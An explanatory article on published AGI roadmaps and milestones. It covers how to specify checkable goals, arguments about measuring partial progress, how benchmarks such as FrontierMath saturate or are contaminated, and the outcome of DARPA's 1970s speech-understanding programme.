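# Published milestones and missed timelines in artificial general intelligence projects

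## What is a staged roadmap to AGI, and why would a project publish one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud; Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's use. Several companies and research groups now say they are trying to build AGI. Some publish a staged roadmap, a sequence of intermediate goals leading to the final one, with or without dates. Others announce only the final goal, or nothing. People who fund, regulate or compete with these projects have to decide how much weight to give a roadmap, and what to conclude when a project misses a date it announced.

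Armed forces and chip makers have long used technology roadmaps, but they came late to AI. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) knew of roadmaps for robotics but of no detailed, explicit one for AI. Brundage also noted that people who draw roadmaps rarely explain their method and often seem to place their five-, ten- and fifteen-year milestones by intuition.

### Targets, forecasts, commitments and triggers

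A milestone is an intermediate goal in a roadmap, stated so that people can judge whether a project has reached it. Many milestones rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but someone must also set a target score and a deadline. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent and human experts about 90. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that so many leading models now score in the high 80s that the exam hardly distinguishes between them. Researchers call this saturation, and it means that a ten-year roadmap needs better tests than those available when it is written.

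Announcements about AGI mix four kinds of statement, which fail in different ways.

A target is a result that a project says it is trying to reach by a given date. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Missing a target may mean only that the work took longer than the project's leaders hoped.

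A forecast states what someone expects to happen and when, ideally with a probability. In one large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. A forecaster need not be working on the technology. One surprise does not refute a forecast, and someone who gave a result a 30 per cent chance has made no obvious mistake if it fails to arrive.

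A commitment is a promise that binds whoever makes it, regardless of what others do. For example, the AI company Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out how it handles the risks of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how version 3.0 of the policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic doesn't publish a report in that time, it has broken the commitment, even if it has good reasons.

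A trigger is a milestone written into a contract or policy, so that reaching it sets off a payment, a right or a safeguard. The only failure would be to reach the milestone and carry on as before. Scaling policies began from this idea. One of the people who developed it in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with a certain level of capability until certain protections were in place. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research and development, and once a model crosses it, the company must pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap.

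In practice, people blur the distinctions between goals, forecasts and commitments. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman also called the intern goal "plausible", which is close to a forecast but gives no numerical probability. Anthropic is more careful, calling the goals in its safety roadmap "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and denying that they are hard commitments. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's official commitments are also soft, so the distinction means less than it seems to.

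### Six parts of a milestone that outsiders can check

An outsider can check a milestone only if the project has settled six things in advance.

1. The capability: what the system should be able to do, in words narrow enough that two readers would picture the same thing. Loose wording is expensive here. The survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later, though the two sound much alike.
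2. The test: the tasks, and the conditions under which the system attempts them. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that developers keep out of training, because a system that has already met the questions may only be recalling the answers. They also want several formats for each ability, so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide the result.
3. The pass mark: the score that counts, and the people who set the standard. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's result is then the share of those people it outperforms.
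4. The date, with a probability. "By 2030" can express near certainty or a wild hope, and readers can't tell which unless the project gives a number.
5. The grader: whoever runs the test and announces the result. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached its intern target "according to our measurements", which is self-grading, the practice by which a project defines its target, measures it and announces the outcome. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.
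6. The rule for revising: how the project may change any of the above, and with how much notice. A project without one can quietly move a date. It also has no honest way to repair a bad test, since every repair will look like cheating.

The goal "toddler-level intelligence by 2012" sets a date but doesn't specify which of a toddler's abilities an AI must match, such as walking, babbling, stacking things or recognising its parents. The table shows how a project might have stated the goal more precisely in January 2010. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) proposed the virtual preschool, but the numbers in the table are invented.

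| Part | "Toddler-level intelligence by 2012", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Capability | In a virtual preschool, an agent builds with blocks, follows simple requests, recalls earlier events and learns by imitation about as well as a three-year-old |
| Test | 60 tasks, 15 for each of the four skills, in playrooms that the developers have never seen; child psychologists write the tasks and keep them secret |
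| Pass mark | For each skill, at least the median score of 100 three-year-olds who do the same tasks while an adult works the controls for them |
| Date and probability | By 31 December 2012, with a 30 per cent chance |
| Grader | A university psychology department that takes no money from the project; it publishes the result, pass or fail |
| Rule for revising | The project may change tasks or date until the end of 2011, in a dated public note that gives the reason and keeps the old version online; after that a miss counts as a miss |

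The new version is much more modest. A critic could fairly say that four skills in a virtual room don't amount to intelligence, but the claim is now definite enough to criticize. Writing the test also exposes choices that weren't visible in the slogan. In one of the sample preschool tasks in Adams and colleagues, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and the agent must say where Sam thinks the ball is. Most children begin to get this right only at around four, so a project that includes the task should stop using the word "toddler".

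### The Knoxville workshop

In October 2009 Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel gathered AGI researchers at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to start work on a shared roadmap. A participant's account, Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, compares the effort to a recent roadmap for nanotechnology, which had helped establish that building machinery atom by atom was feasible. The AGI group wanted milestones and metrics. The group's main problem, the participant wrote, was that nobody really knew how intelligence works, or whether it rests on a few powerful principles or "a huge kludge of random techniques".

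In the paper that came out of the workshop, Adams and colleagues explain that a technology roadmap usually draws a single line of milestones from a known starting point to an agreed result. They had neither a known starting point nor an agreed result, so they modelled theirs on a road atlas. They mapped the terrain first, placed milestones on it, and left researchers to choose their own routes.

The roadmap charts child development along two axes. The first follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose stages begin with sensing and moving (birth to two), followed by words and mental images that are not yet logically connected (two to six), then basic logic and arithmetic, and finally, from adolescence on, reasoning about hypothetical events. The second follows Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children get from other people. It runs from turning speech into silent thought, through doing with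 help what the child can't yet do alone, to using cultural tools such as books and calculators.

They took their end goal from a proposal by Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of the field. In 2005 Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" that would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of jobs, which includes roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal and marriage counsellor. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, took the sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The measure is attractive because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, and employers already have a view on what counts as acceptable work. Its weakness is that engineers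 could raise the fraction by writing a separate program for each job, whereas Nilsson was arguing for general systems that people could teach.

The group counted seven test scenarios between birth and full employment, with Nilsson's goal as the end point. In one, a program has to learn a wide range of video games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the screen, the sound and the controller. Others put an agent through preschool, a grade-school reading curriculum, the retelling of stories and films, or a real high-school class that it attends as an avatar. Another is the Wozniak test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot must knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, and brew coffee to the householder's taste, which most ten-year-olds can do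 with a little practice. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

Adams and colleagues refused to put the abilities in order. Researchers in robotics and deep learning tend to begin with seeing and moving and leave language for later, while those who favour logic often do the reverse. Under any fixed order, one group would have ranked ahead of the other before anyone had built anything.

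They did offer a rule of thumb for progress. A system that did well in several scenarios on tasks covering a quarter of their competency areas could claim interesting progress.Covering half would be very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent its makers could say they were almost there. They admitted that there was no obvious way to turn this into a precise measure. They also saw that a project might game a long list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each one and switching between them. Of the six parts above, the roadmap covers capabilities well and gives a respectable sketch of the tests. It leaves the pass marks for later work and has no dates and no grader, so a project could not miss a deadline on it or quite be shown to have reached the goal.

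### GoodAI's stages

GoodAI, a Prague company that the video-game developer Marek Rosa founded to build AGI, published its plan in November 2016. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) sets out the plan as a partly ordered list of skills. Programmers build some skills into the system, and the system learns the rest from a curriculum. Every stage has an environment and a teacher, which together pass on a set of useful skills to a learner.

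Stage 0 is the period before anyone has written code. At Stage 1 the AI has learned nothing but has some built-in abilities, most importantly the ability to learn new skills by reusing old ones. At Stage 2 a teacher corrects the AI with an error signal, and it learns simple general skills, including a basic language. By Stage 3 the teacher can mostly give instructions and feedback in words, and the AI explores on its own. Stage 4 is human-level AI, which can solve as many tasks as most people, at least as accurately, and then continues to improve itself.

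Rosa and Feyereisl argue that skipping to the middle of GoodAI's list would defeat its purpose, because each skill should build on earlier ones. By that standard, even chess remains an open problem until a system learns it gradually. This makes the plan more useful than the Knoxville map as a work schedule but less useful for measuring other projects' progress, since a rival that reached human-level AI another way would have failed most of GoodAI's milestones.

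The stages in GoodAI's roadmap have no dates. Rosa (2016), in *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review*, called the roadmap "a living document" that would be updated as work went on, and GoodAI later replaced it with a research roadmap for 2021/22. That is a sensible way to run research, but outsiders can hold the company to very little.

One small part of the plan was much easier to check. From February to August 2017, GoodAI ran a public competition in gradual learning, with a first prize of $15,000 for an agent that completed a secret set of tasks in the fewest steps. Outsiders entered eight agents, which GoodAI's staff tested. GoodAI's *Gradual learning* records that no agent finished the tasks and the best completed close to 25 per cent of them. The company withheld the prize and published the result. A project can therefore define a step toward AGI precisely enough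 to report that nobody has completed it, at least when the step is small and the deadline is a few months away.

### Reasons for publishing and reasons against

A project that publishes the intermediate steps in its plan to build AGI exposes its reasoning to people who can find fault with it. Each step it completes is also evidence of competence, long before the project could deliver the final result. Brundage's remark about intuition is a reason for caution, though. A list of steps is easy to write, so outsiders learn more from the steps a project has completed than from the ones it has listed.

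Published milestones also let researchers compare approaches. Adams and colleagues expected groups with quite different methods to learn more from one another if they worked on the same tasks, with or without a formal contest. Rosa and Feyereisl urged other companies and institutes to publish their own roadmaps and proposed an AI Roadmap Institute to translate them into a common form.

A public goal can help departments within a project cooperate. Anthropic hopes that its safety roadmap will act as a "forcing function" for work that needs many teams with different bosses. A public goal can also coordinate a whole industry. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips, and chip makers then built their joint roadmaps on it, each knowing that it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep pace. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling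 prophecy".

Another reason to publish a roadmap is accountability to the people who pay for the work or will live with its results. Altman said that announcing the intern goal was in the public interest because the effects might be so large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that the company wants to inform public debate and encourage other laboratories to disclose their progress. Donors and voters can use such a goal to hold the company accountable only if they can tell whether the company has met it.

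However, some researchers doubt that partial progress toward general intelligence can be measured. If the parts of a mind show their abilities only when they work together, a sound project may have little to show for years, and a staged plan will push it toward impressive demonstrations that don't bring it closer to general intelligence.

Adding dates to a roadmap creates another way to fail. Nobody knows beforehand how hard an open research problem is, so a team with a good approach can still finish three years late. Observers may then dismiss the approach because the team missed its schedule. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, took that risk when it published a timetable in 2011.

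Publishing a roadmap may also push rivals to move faster. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and so may speed up what they predict. A rival who reads that OpenAI intends to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 has a reason to hurry. A roadmap detailed enough for outsiders to check may also reveal how the work is done, which is why OpenAI weighs disclosure against security and the protection of proprietary information.

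## Can partial progress toward general intelligence be measured?

In 2011, the year of OpenCog's timetable, its founder Ben Goertzel also argued, with Wigmore, that there may be no good way to tell how far an unfinished AGI has come (*Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*). Researchers can easily think of tests for a finished AGI, such as passing for a human in a text chat or graduating from a university under the same rules as everyone else, but nobody has a comparable test for a system that is 25 or 50 per cent of the way there. Wozniak's coffee test and several other scenarios from the Knoxville roadmap are candidates. However, whenever one researcher thinks a task captures the core of the problem, another can imagine a narrow program that does it by a shortcut, and they can only find out who is right if many people try very hard for a long time.

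### Tricky cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore call a property of a system "tricky" if a small change to how the system is built can destroy that property. They suspect that general intelligence is tricky, at least when computing power is limited.

Partial progress may be hard to measure partly because of cognitive synergy, meaning that the parts of a mind produce general intelligence only by working together. Suppose that human-level intelligence needs ten components, such as several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. A system with all ten would match a person, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything. Goertzel and Wigmore use this example only to show how late in the work results might arrive. They don't think exactly ten components are needed, and they expect many routes to AGI, with different components.

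*Tricky* cognitive synergy is a stronger hypothesis. It holds that for any task and any six of the ten components, engineers could build a much simpler system that does the task better than those six. Goertzel and Wigmore find this plausible because a component that has to work with nine others must be more flexible than one that works alone, which makes it more complicated and harder to build. They noticed this in OpenCog, where tightly integrating an AI process with the others usually took more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

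If they are right, tests of partial progress rank projects in the wrong order, because a team that takes a shortcut would outscore a team that has built 60% of a real AGI on every intermediate test.

A hypothetical system has five parts, each of which works at some level between 0 and 1. If the parts contribute separately, the average of their levels is a fair summary of the whole system. If each part depends on all the others, the product of their levels is more accurate.

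| The five parts | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.9 and one at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| The same, after engineers perfect one of the good parts | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| All five at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The system in the top row is about three-quarters finished as measured by the average, but the product shows that it barely works, and a single-purpose program that scores 0.3 would beat it easily. Perfecting a good part makes almost no difference to the product. Repairing the bad part raises it from 0.07 to 0.59, and observers who had dismissed the project will think the breakthrough happened without any earlier progress.

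Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they have proved nothing. Their conclusion, that developers shouldn't worry much about impressive intermediate results, is also convenient for anyone running a slow AGI project. They anticipated that suspicion and replied that they would love a rigorous measure, partly because it would help them persuade sceptics and funders.

A more serious problem is that the argument can be used to defend bad projects as well as good ones. A sound design with four parts missing and a design that will never work both score near zero, so a funder who accepts the argument has no reason to back or abandon either.

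Readers of the essay looked for other evidence that a funder could use. Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, would have asked each project to show how its system had learned a skill, and would have ignored a coffee-making robot without that history. Goertzel answered that a developer could fake the history by programming the finished skill and releasing it in stages. A reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment recognised the problem from patients with brain injuries. Planning depends on several mental processes, so when a patient can't plan, it is hard to tell which process has failed. Simpler tasks would help locate the fault, but they are also the easiest tasks for narrow programs to do.

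The hypothesis still allows one kind of milestone. If synergy is real, performance should jump when certain parts are joined, and removing a part should lower scores on many tasks at once. A project could predict the size of these changes before connecting the parts, and a failed prediction would be evidence against the design even while every score is still low.

Other researchers were more hopeful about measuring partial progress. Rohrer (2011), in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a "direction task", in which a human coach directs a machine through a job it has never done, in a place it has never been. Because the task is not chosen in advance, a developer would struggle to write a shortcut for it. But Rohrer conceded that the idea might be too idealistic and needed more definition before anyone could use it. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*,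 still called measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic" than tests of the final goal.

### An ill-structured problem

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming anything about components. He uses Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. In a well-structured problem, such as chess, the solver knows what counts as a solution, which positions are possible and which moves lead from one to another. Roitblat thinks general intelligence is an ill-structured problem because nobody can list the moves. Part of what makes a system generally intelligent is its ability to invent new ones. Nobody can say how many moves remain without a list of them.

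Roitblat adds that some problems give no sign that a solution is near. One example is trying to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two opposite corners have been cut off, leaving 62 squares. This is impossible, because each domino covers one square of each colour and the two missing corners were the same colour. Someone who sees this has solved the problem at once. A patient person can place 30 dominoes and seem almost finished without getting any closer to that solution. Roitblat expects that AGI will need discoveries of this sort, and that progress may therefore seem to stop for years and then finish quickly.

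He wrote that current models could not solve insight problems to which nobody knows the answer, but in 2026 AI systems settled several such problems in mathematics. His complaint that people do the hard part, which is framing the problem, has held up better, since a mathematician had posed those problems and other people had chosen which ones to try.

Even if Roitblat is right about the remaining distance, developers can still measure what a system does now. They can check whether it has gained an ability since last year without knowing how many discoveries are left. Such gains can be good milestones, as long as the project doesn't describe them as percentages of the way to AGI.

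### Levels, profiles and a single score

Google DeepMind has tried to measure progress by performance alone. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed Levels of AGI, modeled partly on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They rated each system on how well it performs compared with people and how wide a range of tasks it can do.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
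|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
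| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are fluent in English. A system receives a general rating at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Morris and colleagues rated them Level 1 overall because they were weaker at most other tasks.

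Rating narrow and general ability separately partly answers Goertzel and Wigmore's worry about shortcuts. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, gets a high rating in the narrow column and none in the general one. But Morris and colleagues had no list of the tasks that make up "most cognitive tasks", and they conceded that nobody could classify systems unambiguously without one. If a company promised Competent AGI by 2027, its critics and supporters could argue indefinitely about whether it had kept the promise.

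Three years later Burnell and colleagues tried to fill that gap with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

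Under the protocol, evaluators first test a system on a broad set of tasks for each of the ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and finally draw up a profile showing where the system ranks among those adults on each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten results into one number, so a system can't make up for poor memory with strong reasoning. If a system falls below the human median on even one faculty, they expect it to struggle with some real tasks. If it is above the median on all ten, it matches at least half the sample on each and will probably do well in many settings. They would want to scrutinize even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten further, because no sample of people covers everything people can do.

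The protocol still lacks many of its tests. Burnell and Kelly announced in March 2026 that Google had found the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and was offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests. The human baseline also raises practical difficulties. If a system is allowed to search the web during a history test, the result reflects its ability to search rather than its memory, so the people in the sample need web access too. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

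*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores progress toward that standard as a single percentage, with equal weight given to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory over decades by studying which abilities tend to go together in human test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

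They describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and expect people to use the best tests available at the time, so their measure should stay useful longer than a benchmark. But two graders may reach different totals, and readers have to decide whether each grader was reasonable.

It is also unclear whether human tests measure the same thing when a machine takes them. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few questions because human abilities are correlated. In the discussion under the 2011 essay, Goertzel wrote that people who solve verbal analogies well tend to have many other useful abilities, whereas the programs that solved them at the time had none. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities directly, but they can't remove it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI,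 points out that the definition also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

Averaging the scores is harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, but they add up the ten scores as though each counted separately. They warn that a system could score 90 per cent in total with zero for storing memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They advise publishing the whole profile along with the total.

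Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calculated how much the choice matters. An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, lets them do so much less. In Fourati's version of the figures, GPT-5 scored 58 by the average and 16 by the geometric mean. A single zero should make the geometric mean zero, but Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10. Fourati prefers a measure that averages over a range of rules that let strong abilities offset weak ones to different degrees. It gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7.

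Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30 instead of zero for storing memories, with nothing else changed. Its average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would go from 16 to about 55. The invented five-part example showed the same pattern, but this calculation uses scores from real models. It still can't establish which rule is right, because that depends on how much a missing ability holds back the others, which is the subject of the synergy argument.

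### Do language models refute the synergy argument?

Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind systems that programmers assemble from parts. Developers of a large language model instead train one network on an enormous amount of text, and many of its abilities improve together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which various abilities closely tracked the amount of computation used in training. GPT-5 also fits poorly with the idea that a mind with missing parts can hardly do anything, because it couldn't store new memories but was excellent at mathematics and could write essays and programs.

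A defender of the argument could answer that language models are themselves the shortcut, that they pass tests because of what is in their training data and are no more a part-built AGI than Deep Blue was. Roitblat comes close to saying this. But if every system that does well on a partial test is classed as narrow for that reason, no result could count against the argument.

A better defence is that the ten abilities in a psychologist's profile are kinds of performance, whereas Goertzel and Wigmore were talking about pieces of machinery. One network produces all of a language model's abilities, so the model's steady improvement doesn't show what a half-assembled OpenCog would do. Some synergy may also appear late. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers make up for missing long-term memory by letting a model read a huge amount of text at once. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of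 computing power, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. A missing part that matters little on short tests could therefore matter a great deal in a long job.

The gains of language models show that tricky cognitive synergy hasn't held for that route, where unfinished systems do more each year and outsiders can see the difference. It could still hold for other designs. If language models reach AGI in this way, the general claim that human-level intelligence depends on tricky synergy will turn out to be false. A company that trains language models can't reasonably cite tricky synergy to explain why it has nothing to show, though a small team with an unusual modular design still can. That team should be ready to predict what will happen when it combines the parts.

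### How benchmarks fail as milestones

Companies that train language models usually have benchmark scores to report, but these scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

One problem is contamination, which happens when test questions or close copies of them get into a system's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material that closely resembles a test. They advise evaluators to reword the questions or write similar new ones, and see whether the score falls. noze's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a computer security test, but 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new material may have been harder, so contamination need not explain the whole difference.

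Developers can train to the test without any leak, by studying the kind of question a benchmark contains and building a system that answers it but lacks the broader ability the benchmark was meant to represent. Roitblat's example is a set of visual puzzles that Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver must say what the drawings in one group have in common that those in the other lack. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev got good results from an ordinary neural network by changing the task. After training on a million images made from 24 basic shapes, the network only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with a group. Kharagorgiev said that this was a simplified version, but a project with "solves Bongard problems" on its roadmap might have reported the result without saying so.

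Even a fair benchmark can become saturated too soon to serve as a long-term milestone. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level mathematics problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, and some of them could take an expert weeks. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. In September 2026, fourteen months after the tier's release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

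### What the FrontierMath scores show

Contamination is an obvious suspicion, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it couldn't. If the company had trained on the answers, the model should have done better on the first group. This comparison covers an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, but any project could provide similar evidence if an outsider kept half the test secret.

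The test also changed while scores were rising. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grader had been marking correct answers to one problem as wrong, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five versions of OpenAI's models that gained from the correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a larger revision in June, when Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another 7. That left 41 private problems, of which GPT-6 Astra must have solved 40 to score 97.6 per cent. The scores of 5 and 97.6 per cent therefore come from slightly different tests. The repairs can't explain most of the rise, but they would have mattered a lot to a project that had promised, say, 80 per cent by the spring of 2026. If all 19 faults affected the marking, even someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 62 per cent before the repairs.

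The rise does show that models became extremely good at hard mathematics problems with known, checkable answers. Open problems are a further step because nobody knows the answers, so no model can have memorised them. On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them from the 652 that were still open. A model has up to $300 of computing per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one by finding a counterexample, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, it solved five.

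That 3 per cent score partly reflects how much work it takes to write formal proofs. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős question earlier in the year, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The score is unlikely to stay low for long, since scores on Tier 4 also began at about 5 per cent.

None of these results is much evidence of ability outside mathematics. Epoch combines many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for mathematics and for software engineering. The leading model differed even between these two related fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

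### What the Remote Labor Index shows

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing general ability, and to Nilsson's employment test. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The same table gives about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed Tier 4 two months earlier.

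A rise of that size is hard to explain by a single trick. A freelance project usually involves several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the result useless to a client, so agents must have become better at completing whole projects. If success at each step depends on the steps before it, the multiplication in the five-part example applies here too. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 70 per cent of the time finishes about 3 per cent of its projects, while one that gets them right 92 per cent of the time finishes about 43 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how moderate improvements in reliability could produce a steep rise in the index.

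The index covers only work people can do remotely, and a client has already defined each job, which Roitblat would call the hard part. It also doesn't test whether an agent learns from one project to the next, as a human freelancer does. An agent could reach a total of 41.3 per cent by completing about four in ten projects of every type, or by completing nearly all of some types and none of the rest. Only the first agent would have the breadth that people usually mean by general intelligence. An AGI project that wanted to use the index as a milestone could publish its success rate for each type of work and set a minimum for the weakest type, so that it couldn't reach the goal just by improving at what its agents already do well.

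## How did government AI programmes fare when they worked to published milestones?

In the 1970s and 1980s the American and Japanese governments funded three large AI programmes with published goals and dates. The programmes were meant to produce computers that could understand speech, drive vehicles or reason with expert knowledge, not AGI. Enough time has passed to see which goals the researchers reached and what their funders did next.

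### Speech Understanding Research, 1971 to 1976

Lawrence Roberts ran the computing office of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In 1971 he wanted a computer that could follow continuous speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A National Academy of Sciences committee advised against trying. Its chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had already complained in print about the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who believed in such machines. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts went ahead anyway, but an advisory board that included the AI pioneer Allen Newell recommended an easier goal of 1,000 words on one narrow subject, with only a few speakers and a quiet room.

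The board's specification was unusually exact for its time. Reddy recounts in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the system had to make semantic errors in fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. A semantic error is a mistake about what the speaker meant, so hearing "a" instead of "the" usually doesn't count. The system could use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, and researchers had five years to build it. DARPA committed $3 million a year and intended to follow the project with a second five-year project. However, the specification did not include a detailed plan for testing the system.

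Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built several systems that it expected to throw away. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, got 31 per cent of sentences right across a range of tasks. Dragon got 49 per cent in 1974 but ran much more slowly. Harpy followed in September 1976 and combined ideas from both. Its developers put every sentence its grammar allowed, with the possible pronunciations, into one large network. Harpy searched this network from the beginning of a sentence to the end, comparing the sounds with each path and keeping only the most promising paths.

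Harpy got 91 per cent of sentences exactly right with five speakers and a 1,011-word vocabulary for finding documents. It made semantic errors in 5 per cent and used about a tenth of the computing that the specification allowed. Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that was "realized on time and within budget".

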